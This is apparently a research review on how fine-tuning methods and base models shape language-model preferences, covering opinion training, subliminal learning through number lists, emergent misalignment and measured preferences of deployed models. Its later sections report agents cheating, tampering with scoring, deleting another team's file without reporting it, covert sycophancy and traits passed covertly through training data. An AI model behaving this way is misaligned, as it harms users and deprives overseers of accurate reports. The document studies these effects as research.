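| Training route | Llama | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 14.3 | 15.9 | 16.0 |
| SFT, DPO | 17.8 | 15.3 | 16.5 |
| SFT, GRPO | 11.7 | 2.1 | 12.8 |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | 3.5 | 5.6 | 4.0 |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | 17.2 | 8.7 | 12.8 |

The route mattered more than the base model. Averages ranged from 4 to 17 points across the five routes, but only from 10 to 13 across the three base models. The base model still mattered with SFT followed by GRPO, where Qwen hardly amplified the mixture while Llama and OLMo amplified it strongly. GRPO results varied considerably between seeds for Qwen and OLMo, but the gap recurs for party, education and religion, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

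On questions that the training data did not cover, agreement still rose as the data became more one-sided, but less steeply. It levelled off once the data were more than about 70% one-sided.

The models partly learned to choose options by their number. When the researchers listed the options in reverse order, most of the trends reversed too, and models that had seemed to favour one group now favoured the other. In the covered questions on religion, the evangelical answer has the higher number 67% of the time, so a model that had only learned to pick high numbers would look fairly evangelical. This habit could also explain some of the apparent generalisation to new questions.

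### How far old preferences survive

In another experiment, Liu and colleagues kept the architecture and pretraining fixed and varied only the model's starting preferences. They used SFT to make 11 copies of Llama whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0% to 99%, then trained each copy again on every mixture.

A second round of SFT on nearly balanced data erased the difference, leaving each copy neutral whatever it had preferred before. DPO on balanced data left the copies' preferences close to where they had started, and it reversed a strong preference only when a clear majority of the answers opposed it. The theory predicts this, since only DPO is anchored to the starting model.

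GRPO also preserved old preferences, even though the researchers had switched off its penalty for moving away from the starting model. This is probably because GRPO learns only from differences between sampled answers. If a model gives one option a probability of 99%, all eight of its samples will pick that option 92% of the time, leaving almost nothing to compare. Combining DPO and GRPO made old preferences even harder to remove, and the results differed between base models. When GRPO came before DPO, 7 of the 11 Qwen copies could not be made neutral by any mixture, compared with 3 Llama copies and no OLMo copies.

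Models with the same measured preference could also differ in how easily a prompt changed their answers. The team told some of them to ignore the question and give the opposing group's answer. Among Llama models that favoured Democrats after two stages of training, this flipped 39% of answers if the first stage had left the model neutral, but 14% if it had already favoured Democrats. The effect of prompts also varied by base model. Among models that had kept a clear preference throughout, prompts that merely mentioned the opposing answer, or attributed it to other people or to researchers, flipped about 9% of Qwen's answers, 2% of OLMo's and 1% of Llama's.

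### Does coverage explain the disagreement?

The four experiments would fit together if fine-tuning data settled the questions they cover and the base model settled the rest. Liu and colleagues provide the only direct test, because they measured both kinds of question in the same models. Their mixtures are symmetrical, so a model with no leaning of its own should average about 50% agreement over all of them. The actual averages, in per cent, were:

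| Agreement with | Covered: Llama, Qwen, OLMo | Largest gap | Not covered: Llama, Qwen, OLMo | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 50.3, 51.8, 49.8 | 2.0 | 50.5, 55.0, 49.8 | 5.2 |
| College graduates | 51.1, 48.3, 49.1 | 2.8 | 48.9, 56.5, 52.9 | 7.6 |
| Evangelical Protestants | 49.0, 49.8, 49.0 | 0.8 | 52.6, 42.9, 49.3 | 9.7 |

The base models differ more on uncovered questions in all three cases, as the explanation predicts. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because the test sets are small and each of the larger gaps amounts to only four or five questions. The averages also aren't independent, since four of the five routes start from the same SFT run on balanced data. After that run, the three base models already ranked in the same order on uncovered questions as they do in the averages. A different seed for that run might have produced a different order, and the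 researchers checked seeds only on covered questions about party.

The other studies fit to varying degrees. Neither Flan nor Tulu-2 was designed to teach or remove cognitive biases, and the base model affected those biases more than the fine-tuning data did. WildChat and Alpaca contain many examples on political topics, and the data determined the models' stances. UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF also include political questions, but their response pairs seldom contrast one stance with another, so the models mostly kept the stances they had. Coverage therefore has to mean more than a shared topic. The politeness study fits only partly. Its datasets bear on honesty and kindness in general and moved both models in the expected direction, but they probably contain few cases of someone judging a friend's cake.

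Three results don't fit the pattern. The synthetic pairs set support directly against opposition, yet DPO moved Llama about twice as far toward opposition as it moved Qwen. Balanced data did not neutralise Llama copies with strong preferences on the questions it covered. Qwen also responded to GRPO quite differently from the other two models on covered questions.

All of these exceptions involve DPO or GRPO. With SFT alone, the three base models amplified the opinion mixtures by nearly the same amount, and a second round of SFT erased earlier preferences. A narrower version of the explanation therefore fits better: SFT can override the base model on questions its data cover, while preference optimisation often leaves some of the starting model's leaning in place even on those questions.

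Even this version relies on comparing studies that differ in many ways besides coverage. The opinion mixtures range from entirely one side to entirely the other, about as large a contrast as data can have, while Flan and Tulu-2 differ mainly in format and range of tasks. This larger contrast alone would probably make the data look more influential in the opinion experiment.

The role of architecture is even harder to judge. These experiments include only transformers, with no state-space or recurrent models, and all but T5 share the same basic layout. The differences between Llama, Qwen and OLMo therefore seem more likely to come from their pretraining data, or from any earlier fine-tuning, than from their architecture.

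## Preferences learned from data that do not mention them

Fine-tuning can also change preferences that the training data never mention. Because no example shows the network what to prefer, the result depends on how the network generalises. Inductive bias can therefore affect the result more here than in any of the experiments with opinions or human judgements.

### A favourite animal in lists of numbers

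Cloud and colleagues discovered the best-known case in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the set-up. A teacher model is given an instruction such as "You love owls" and then continues short lists of numbers. The researchers discard every continuation that contains anything other than numbers. A student, a copy of the same model without the instruction, trains on the remaining lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often names the teacher's. After training on 25,800 lists from a teacher told to love cats, a Qwen2.5-7B student in one of the paper's runs named cats 87% of the time.

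It isn't certain that the student acquires a preference. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that studies of preference transfer use teachers that favour an animal, so they can't distinguish a liking for that animal from a general readiness to mention it. The effect can also depend on the system prompt. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen on numbers from a teacher told to love wolves. The student named wolves in 50% of answers when tested with the system prompt used in training, but in only 13% when tested without one, compared with 9% before training.

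The training method also matters a great deal. On the 25,800 lists, Feng and colleagues got 87% with the smallest possible LoRA adapter and 3% when they trained all the parameters. Nief and colleagues had concluded from similar results that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA, but Feng and colleagues found strong transfer without LoRA when they used 500,000 lists. Nief and colleagues also found no effect in Llama 3.1, but Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, got a Llama 3.1 student to name the teacher's animal almost every time. Finding no effect with one training method therefore doesn't show that a model family is immune.

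### The gradient argument

Cloud and colleagues also proved that a student with the same starting parameters as its teacher should move toward it, whatever the training data are about. The core of the argument concerns a single small step:

1. Teacher and student both start with parameters θ. The teacher moves a small distance Δ from θ as it learns to favour owls.
2. This changes the teacher's output on a number prompt by about JΔ, where the matrix J records how much each parameter affects each output.
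3. The student is still at θ, so its output differs from the teacher's by JΔ. One gradient step to reduce the squared difference changes the student's parameters by η JᵀJΔ, where η is the learning rate.
4. The product of the two moves is Δ · η JᵀJΔ = η |JΔ|². A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher. It moves partly toward the teacher whenever the owl training has changed the number outputs at all.
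5. If Δ was itself a gradient step that reduced the teacher's error on questions about owls, the student's error on those questions falls too.

Step 3 uses the same J for both models, which is only correct if they have the same parameters. To see what happens otherwise, suppose a model has two parameters, a and b. Its score for owls is a, and its score for writing the number 087 is a + b. Owl training raises the teacher's a by 1, which also raises its score for 087 by 1. An identical student matches this by raising a and b by 0.5 each, so its owl score rises by 0.5. In a student with a different architecture, the score for 087 might be b − a. Gradient descent would then raise b by 0.5 and lower a by 0.5. This student fits the numbers equally well, but its owl score falls by 0.5.

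*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) explains that the proof covers only the student's first step, and that the student can drift in unrelated directions over the rest of training. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) measured the later steps in a small image network that copied only a teacher's auxiliary outputs, which don't stand for any digit. On 78% of steps, the update also pointed toward better digit recognition. The average cosine between the two directions was only 0.008, but the effect evidently added up, because the student ended up recognising 55% of digits, where guessing would give 10%.

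Most language-model teachers still have the parameters θ, because researchers give them an instruction instead of training them. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for this case in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They found that the instruction acts much like steering the teacher in one direction, and that the student learns a similar direction from the teacher's lists of numbers. When they removed this direction from the teacher while it wrote the lists, the student acquired almost no preference. The direction's effect on numbers is specific to each model, so a different model can't easily recover it from the lists.

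### What teacher and student have to share

The early tests found no transfer of preferences between different models. According to *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026), the owl preference that Cloud and colleagues studied did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Blank and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5-7B student on numbers from a Qwen2.5-7B teacher, and its rate of naming cats rose from 2% to 68%. When they tested preferences for cats, dogs and tigers between Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-3-7B, in both directions, no rate rose by more than 1.3 percentage points, and several fell. Rates for students of four other sizes from the Qwen2.5 family changed by between −3.7 and +0.7 points. The Qwen2.5 models presumably share most of their training data and design, so sharing those is not enough for a preference to transfer.

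Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested the possible reasons separately by varying what the teacher and student had in common. They used small pretrained models, mainly Pythia with 160 million parameters. The control students were trained on numbers from a model with no added preference. The table shows how many students gave the animal a higher probability than any control did, and how much the probability rose among those students.

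| What differs between teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Order of the pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Starting parameters of pretraining | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both of these | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Size (160 or 410 million parameters) | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Family (Pythia or OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

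Some transfer therefore occurs between different models, but it is weak, as Feng and colleagues also found for base models. It is weak even between two Pythia models with the same architecture and corpus if their starting parameters and data order differ, and it is hardly any weaker between model families. So the failure of a preference to pass from Qwen to OLMo is not evidence that architecture matters. Both Pythia and OLMo are transformers, so the experiment can't show what would happen with a state-space student.

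Models also differ in which features of the numbers transmit the preference. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers that had the same overall frequencies, Pythia students still acquired 40–92% of the original effect, but OLMo students acquired only 5–36%. In OLMo, most of the signal seems to depend on which number follows which.

Hadley and Gultepe tested whether preferences transfer through meaningful associations between animals and numbers. For example, a model told to love cats might write more nines because cats are said to have nine lives. If transfer relied on such associations, random noise in the model's parameters should weaken it. When they added the same noise to teacher and student, transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. This suggests that preferences transfer mostly through accidental connections, which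 separately trained models would not be expected to share.

### Political leanings in exam answers

In a more realistic experiment, a preference did pass between families. Liu and colleagues had trained Llama-3.1-8B on different mixtures of group opinions, and they used pairs of the resulting models as teachers. In each pair, one teacher sided mostly with one group, such as Democrats, and the other with a second group, such as Republicans. Each teacher answered 5,000 questions from WinoGrande (sentence puzzles with two numbered options), MMLU (exam questions with four lettered options) or GSM8K (school mathematics with written solutions). Smaller student models from three families then trained on the answers. The preference gap is the difference between the two students of a pair in how much they agree with the first group.

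| Model | Gap on questions in the teachers' opinion training | Gap on other opinion questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B teachers | 62.8 points | 29.2 points |
| OLMo-2-1B students | 5.6 points | 3.8 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B students | 3.6 points | 3.8 points |
| Qwen3-1.7B students | 1.5 points | 1.0 points |

The students acquired between 2% and 9% of the teachers' gap on the questions in the first column. The OLMo students acquired at least as much as the Llama students, so being from the teacher's model family gave no clear advantage.

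The Qwen gap might be due to chance. In the main experiments, agreement scores varied between seeds with a standard deviation of roughly 1 to 8 points. If each student's score had a standard deviation of 4 points, the difference between two students would have a standard deviation of 5.7, and the average difference over the 45 pairs for each student model would have a standard error of about 0.8. The OLMo and Llama gaps are much larger than that.

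None of the training questions asks for an opinion, but the answers can still convey one fairly openly. The clearest problem is WinoGrande, where the teachers scored 54%, barely better than guessing, and their answers mostly reflected a habit of choosing one number. They answered "1" to between 13% and 95% of the questions, depending on their opinion training. A student can copy this habit and apply it to opinion questions, which also have numbered options, so avoiding "1" could again be mistaken for an evangelical leaning.

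This can't be the whole explanation, because the average gap was also positive for MMLU and GSM8K. The MMLU teachers chose each letter about equally often, but some MMLU questions cover moral disputes and foreign policy, where a political leaning could directly affect the answer. A leaning has far less opportunity to affect solutions to arithmetic problems, so the GSM8K result is the strongest evidence that a leaning can pass between model families through data that don't mention it. The evidence would be stronger if the students had kept their leanings when the options were listed in reverse order, but Liu and colleagues report that test only for models trained directly on opinions.

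The result may be compatible with the number experiments, because only large effects seem to need a shared starting model. Gaps of 1 to 6 points are about the size of the effects that Tang and colleagues found between separately trained models, although the two measures differ.

### Bad advice with broad effects

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, and it began to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, such as telling users to electrocute themselves. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. Turner and colleagues then produced it by fine-tuning models of several families and sizes on incorrect advice. The training data in both studies contain something objectionable, but no examples of most of the behaviour that changes.

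Studies of the effect used different data and tests, which made families hard to compare. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight models on the same 13 datasets with the same settings. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour and left out test questions on the subject of the training data. They expressed each change as a share of the largest possible rise, as the study of 66 values did for increases, so a rise in deception from 50% to 70% is a shift of 0.4. Averaged over the 13 datasets, the shifts include:

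| Model | All eight behaviours | Deception | Sycophancy | Dangerous content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.22 | 0.58 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.08 | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
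| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Nearly all the changes went in the same direction. In the first six models, all eight behaviours became more common. Models trained on the same questions with good answers hardly changed, so the bad answers caused the shift, rather than fine-tuning itself.

The size of the change varies widely, and a model's family doesn't predict it well. The Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models shifted by similar amounts on average, while newer models from the same two developers shifted much less. The pattern across behaviours seems more consistent within a family. Both Gemma 3 models shifted further toward deception than the Qwen3 models, and less toward sycophancy. This evidence is only suggestive because it comes from two models per family and one seed for each run.

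Some of the variation probably comes from the method. Ministral lost almost 7 points on tests of ability, so part of its high score may reflect general damage to the model. All eight models were also trained at a single learning rate, and Feng and colleagues' experience with LoRA shows how misleading a single setting can be. But the starting model does seem to matter. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity before narrow training to partly predict how well it would behave on particular questions afterward.

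Qwen3.8-27B is the only model here with a substantially different architecture, a hybrid in which 48 of the 64 layers use a state-space design. Its rate of bad behaviour rose only from 13.5% to 13.7%. Domingues and colleagues suggest that their adapters had less influence on this model because they left the state-space parts of those layers unchanged. If so, the architecture made the training method less effective, and the result doesn't show that it generalises differently from the same data. An earlier model in the series, Qwen3.6-27B, did learn indirectly when Dubiński and colleagues placed adapters on all its linear layers. After training on number lists from a teacher steered to cheat at chess, it tried to cheat in 58% of games, up from 11%.

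### Why some signals cross between families

Training on bad advice changes most models in the same direction, while training on a teacher model's number lists strongly affects only copies of that teacher. This is probably because models trained on similar text have learned similar things about what bad advice implies, such as that its author is careless or malicious. They have not learned any similar shared association between owls and the number 087.

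Two experiments with ordinary text support this. In phantom transfer, a teacher model is told to love something, such as the United Kingdom, and then answers everyday instructions. The researchers remove every answer that seems to refer to the country, but the preference can still pass to other model families. According to Feng and colleagues, later investigations found faint traces of the preference in the remaining text, and people and language models could often identify them.

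The other method, logit-linear selection, picks pairs from an existing preference dataset. The teacher compares the two answers in each pair with and without an instruction such as one to flatter the user:

score = log(odds of the preferred answer with the instruction) − log(odds without it)

If the instruction raises the odds from 2:1 to 3:1, the score is log 3 − log 2, or about 0.4. The researchers keep only the highest-scoring pairs. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that pairs selected this way for sycophancy or misalignment strengthened the chosen trait in every student model tested, compared with randomly selected pairs. No one wrote the instruction or the trait into the dataset, but the selected answers probably lean slightly toward flattery or malice in ways that any competent language model can detect.

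Different model families tend to learn the same preference to different degrees when the meaning of the data implies it. If the preference is conveyed only through one network's accidental connections, even a network with the same architecture but a different seed mostly fails to learn it. The weak transfer between separately trained models doesn't fit either case neatly. Perhaps a few of the links between animals and numbers have a meaning that models share, or perhaps similar training produces some similar accidental connections.

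## What deployed models prefer, and how far they agree

Studies of deployed models control only the test questions, so they can show how much the models agree but not why. Nearly all of these models are transformers, as far as is publicly known.

### Turning choices into utilities

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. The 500 outcomes included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers repeated each question, with the outcomes in both orders, to measure how often each model chose each outcome. Since 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, they used an algorithm to pick the pairs likely to be most informative.

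They then placed all the outcomes on one scale. Their Thurstonian model gives each outcome an average utility μ and a standard deviation σ, and predicts

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

Φ is the area under a bell curve up to the given point. Suppose one outcome has an average utility of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.6, and another has 0.4 and 0.8. The gap is 0.6 and the combined spread is √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1, so the model should choose the first outcome 73% of the time. Fitting adjusts μ and σ until these predictions match the model's choices as closely as possible. The more capable a model was, the better a single scale described its choices. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

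To compare two models, the researchers took the cosine between their lists of utilities, u and v:

cosine = Σ u_i v_i / √(Σ u_i² × Σ v_i²)

For example, one model might give three outcomes utilities of 1, 0 and −1, while another gives them 1, −1 and 0. They agree on the best outcome but disagree about the other two, and the cosine is 0.5.

Models with higher scores on MMLU, a set of exam questions, had more similar utilities, even across model families. Mazeika and colleagues call this utility convergence and show it in a chart of all pairs of models rather than as a single number. They suggest that overlapping pretraining data causes it, by analogy with the claim that representations converge as models improve.

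Similarity would also rise if capable models answered more consistently. Suppose all models had the same underlying utilities, but each fitted list contained independent noise. The expected cosine would be the variance of the true utilities divided by the total variance. It would be 0.5 if the noise variance equaled the true variance, and 0.9 if the noise variance were a ninth of that. The weaker models in the study were less decisive and more prone to cyclic preferences, so their fitted utilities are probably noisier. Some of the apparent convergence could therefore come from lower noise in the stronger models' fitted utilities.

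The researchers also measured utilities for 150 proposals on US policy. Most models' preferences were close together compared with those of more than 30 politicians and party averages. However, the researchers obtained the politicians' preferences by telling Llama 3.3 70B to simulate the politicians. If Llama exaggerated the differences between politicians, the models would look more alike by comparison.

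### Choosing a task and then doing it

Wang and colleagues, who had models start on the tasks they chose, tested 20 models from ten developers. One experiment used 200 questions of ten types. Nine types, such as requests for explanations, troubleshooting and relationship advice, came from Quora. For the tenth type, "leisure", the team let models write about anything they liked, then had a model invent questions that would prompt similar essays. Another experiment used 180 tasks across nine sectors of the economy from GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work.

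After correcting for the order of the options, the team compared every pair of models:

| What the models ranked | Number of items | Median rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Types of question | 10 | 0.79 |
| Individual questions | 200 | 0.63 |
| Job sectors | 9 | 0.53 |
| Individual job tasks | 180 | 0.46 |

The median correlation of 0.79 is high largely because the models agree about what they like most and least. Nearly every model liked leisure questions best, and all 20 disliked ethical judgements and requests for recommendations. If two models put leisure first and these two types last, but ranked the other seven types at random, their correlation would still average 0.65. The models clearly share some strong likes and dislikes, but the median is weaker evidence that they agree about the types in between.

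For job sectors, some pairs of models had correlations near zero or slightly negative. With only nine sectors, the correlation between two unrelated rankings has a standard deviation of 0.35, so the result for any one pair is imprecise. The median is more precise because it covers 190 pairs. The correlations for individual questions and tasks may be too low, since each item appeared in only eight or nine comparisons per model.

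On job tasks, models agreed more with models of similar capability than with weaker or stronger ones. Noise alone would not produce this pattern, because it would make weak models agree less with one another than with strong models. Models' preferences therefore seem to change somewhat with capability.

All 20 models tended to avoid questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. At the average effect size, a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14% of the time. Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy, in which the model avoids having to disappoint the person but doesn't flatter them.

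The models were less alike when they could act freely than when they wrote essays. They wrote 400 essays on topics they chose themselves. A labelling model classed 84% of these as "contemplative", and the most common themes were memory and attention. But when the team gave the models free time with a terminal and web access, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw mathematical patterns, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. Agreement about what to write may therefore not predict what models do as agents.

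### Air travel and moral judgements

Models agree much less about where to fly. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, gave models a traveller's age and education, a departure airport and a list of 300 US airports, and asked for the probability of each destination. They tested three sizes each of Llama, Qwen and Mistral, asking each question up to 20 times. A given model's top destinations soon stopped changing as the question was repeated, but they differed between models of different sizes. The table averages the Llama results over 20 kinds of traveller. Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far two distributions lie from their average, is zero if they are identical.

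| Llama models compared | Jensen–Shannon divergence | Overlap between top fives | Same top destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B and 405B | 0.36 | 0.12 | 30% |
| 8B and 70B | 0.47 | 0.08 | 5% |
| 8B and 405B | 0.50 | 0.08 | 20% |

An overlap of 0.12 means that two lists of five airports had roughly one in common. That is low, but about ten times the overlap expected by chance with 300 airports. When the researchers compared all three families on a single case, model sizes differed about as much within Qwen and within Mistral as within Llama.

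Huang and colleagues conclude that the choice of model affects the answers more than the wording of the prompt. Their results clearly support this when an 8B model replaces a much larger one. But changing the traveller's age in the prompt produced a divergence of 0.33, which is not reliably different from the 0.36 between the two largest Llama models. They also studied restaurants and household products, where they mainly tested how quickly one model's answers stabilize.

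The three Llama models presumably share most of their design and much of their training data, so even models with similar architectures can disagree this much. The preferences here are also weak. The larger Llama models gave their top destination a probability of only about 17%, whereas a typical model in Wang and colleagues' experiment would choose its favourite type of question over its least favourite 97% of the time.

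Stronger preferences seem to go with more agreement in other settings too. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust*, asked 12 models which of two equivalent news stories, attributed to different outlets, met higher journalistic standards. They ran similar tests with scientific journals and online shops. Models with strong preferences among sources ranked them similarly, while small models had weaker preferences and agreed less with the others. Some of this agreement may come from shared knowledge of the sources' reputations rather than shared preference.

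On moral questions, agreement depends partly on the developer. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) had 21 models from six developers rate how wrong 116 acts were, on a scale from 0 to 4. The acts included copying a classmate's exam answers, a violation of fairness, and joking with competitors about one's own company's bad year, a violation of loyalty. On average, the models judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly than a representative sample of Americans did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity more leniently.

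Models from the same developer tended to cluster, and OpenAI's were especially lenient about disloyalty. Kirgis scored most OpenAI and xAI models from their token probabilities and the other models from ten sampled answers. This difference could account for some of the clustering but not all of it, because the xAI models were closer to the human average and well away from OpenAI's. For almost every developer, larger and newer models were further from the human average, in much the same direction. So models can keep their developer's profile while coming to share a tendency that most people lack.

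### One model, several rankings

All these comparisons assume that each model has one set of preferences. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this assumption with seven models and four kinds of choice. Two were matters of judgement (which joke is funnier, and whom a runaway car should hit) and two were factual (which city has more people, and which isotope has the longer half-life).

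If a model chooses by a single ranking plus random error, and it picks A over B 60% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, it must pick A over C at least 70% of the time. The models broke this rule far more often than chance would explain in nearly every case, even when the wording and the order of options stayed the same. For instance, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

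A mixture of consistent rankings can produce such a cycle. Suppose a model answers a third of the time from the ranking A, B, C, a third from B, C, A and a third from C, A, B. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in two thirds of choices. Chawla and colleagues fitted mixtures of this kind, and in most cases the mixtures predicted new choices at least as well as a single ranking did. For the car dilemmas, the effective number of rankings ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, compared with 2.6 for people.

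This result is compatible with Mazeika and colleagues' finding that cycles are rare. In the example above, a model that picks A over C only 55% of the time breaks the condition without creating a cycle. Many of the 500 outcomes in *Utility Engineering* also differ greatly from one another, which makes them easier to rank consistently than the victims of a car accident.

Average rankings can therefore hide both disagreement and agreement between models. GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3.6 35B had similar average rankings of the victims, but some of the rankings within their mixtures disagreed. DeepSeek-R1 14B and GPT-OSS 20B differed on average but had some similar rankings in their mixtures. Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 4 31B are from the same family, yet their average rankings correlated at only 0.06. Gemma 4 protected children and pregnant women and sacrificed executives and criminals, which matches the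 most common human ranking. Gemma 3 matched neither of the two main human rankings.

A mixture of rankings doesn't necessarily reflect a mixture of values. Describing OLMo 3 7B's answers about city populations took nearly five rankings, even though only one is correct. DeepSeek-R1 14B put Denver third of 50 cities in two of its rankings and 41st in the most common one. Chawla and colleagues interpret this as confusion about particular cities. They also acknowledge that errors correlated across items could produce the same patterns as a mixture of rankings.

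### The same question inside a different job

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether preferences depend on the task a model is doing when it chooses. The study reduced the 500 outcomes to 50 and presented each pair in five settings. In one, the model saw only the question, as in earlier studies. In the other four, it had to choose while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script.

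Across settings, each model's rankings of the 50 outcomes correlated at 0.96 on average, but 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings. Both can be true because the outcomes fall into broad categories. All the models put saving lives above receiving money, and receiving money above going into debt. If differences between categories account for 80% of the variation in utilities, two lists that agree about the categories but are unrelated within them will still correlate at 0.8. Similarly, two models' utilities can look very similar overall while the models disagree about closer choices.

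Rankings changed most across settings for animals, human lives and the model's own continuation, and least for world events such as nuclear war. When the setting was a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing a single death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when the setting was a video script, and for none in the other three settings.

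Trade-offs between outcomes were less stable still. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would give up roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and treated such exchange rates as properties of the model. Trhlik and colleagues found that for a typical pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across five settings was 2.5 times the lowest. Random error accounts for some of this gap, since noisy estimates would differ even if the true rate were the same in every setting. But when they had models rank countries instead of outcomes, changing the setting affected the rankings much more than rewording the prompt or changing how randomly the model sampled its answers.

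When ranking 15 countries on matters such as which has "better vibes", all five models favoured richer countries more than average across settings when asked the bare question, and less than average when writing a video script. Most comparisons between models use the bare question, so they may partly measure a shared reaction to that format.

### How often agents cheat

Models differ far more in how they behave on real tasks than in how they rank question types. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, reports how often 20 models cheat as agents, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary to reach a goal. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that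 another team was using and did not report the deletion.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and its GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%. Google's models varied much more, with rates of 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon, 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen and, according to Faisal, 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The developer still matters, since the seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI or Anthropic. But models from the same developer probably share much of their design, so the wide spread among Google's models more likely reflects size or later training than basic architecture.

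A cheating rate also reflects factors other than preference. A model may cheat because it can't do the task properly or doesn't realise that a shortcut is forbidden, and a model that recognises it is being tested may behave better than usual. Some cheating may also go undetected, so AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, treats the rates from the automated monitor in its own tests as lower bounds.

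Cheating also depends heavily on the situation. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six leading models. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated, although such agents rarely cheated when working alone. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Two models with equally low rates in Gray Swan's tests might therefore behave differently in a team.

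### What could make deployed models agree

Deployed models do share some preferences, such as a liking for leisure questions, but this agreement can't show that architecture is irrelevant. Nearly all the models in these studies are transformers, so they would also agree if the transformer design itself caused the preference. The agreement has at least four other possible causes, which studies of deployed models have tested very unevenly.

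Researchers most often suggest that models agree because they were trained on shared web text. Mazeika and colleagues propose this explanation for agreement in utilities, and Khan and colleagues propose it for preferences among news sources and shops. Neither team varied the pretraining text, and Wang and colleagues had no pretrained-only versions of their models. Overlapping text evidently doesn't guarantee agreement, since Llama and Gemma leaned toward different values even before instruction tuning.

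Models are also trained on one another's output, either through deliberate distillation or because the web now contains so much generated text. This could produce some agreement, since Llama teachers passed a faint political leaning to students from other model families through exam answers. None of the studies of deployed models measured how much of the models' agreement comes from such training.

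A third possibility is that models agree because their developers have similar aims in post-training. The most relevant evidence comes from two models in Khan and colleagues' study that both started from the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B. Meta trained one to follow instructions, and DeepSeek trained the other on reasoning written by its R1 model. Their preferences among sources differed markedly, although their architecture and pretraining were the same. Since different post-training can make models' preferences diverge, similar post-training could plausibly make them converge, but no study has tested this directly. Kirgis found that models cluster by developer, which would also fit this explanation, but could not separate the effects of post-training from those of pretraining.

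Wang and colleagues doubt that developers' aims explain all the preferences that models share, because some of these preferences conflict with those aims. Many of the models they tested chose the shorter version of a task more often when it was tedious, such as sorting words, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. Developers want models that will do tedious work, and presumably reward them for it. But a shared dislike of tedium could still be an unintended effect of post-training. Training on insecure code, for example, has made models give harmful advice on other subjects, which nobody intended.

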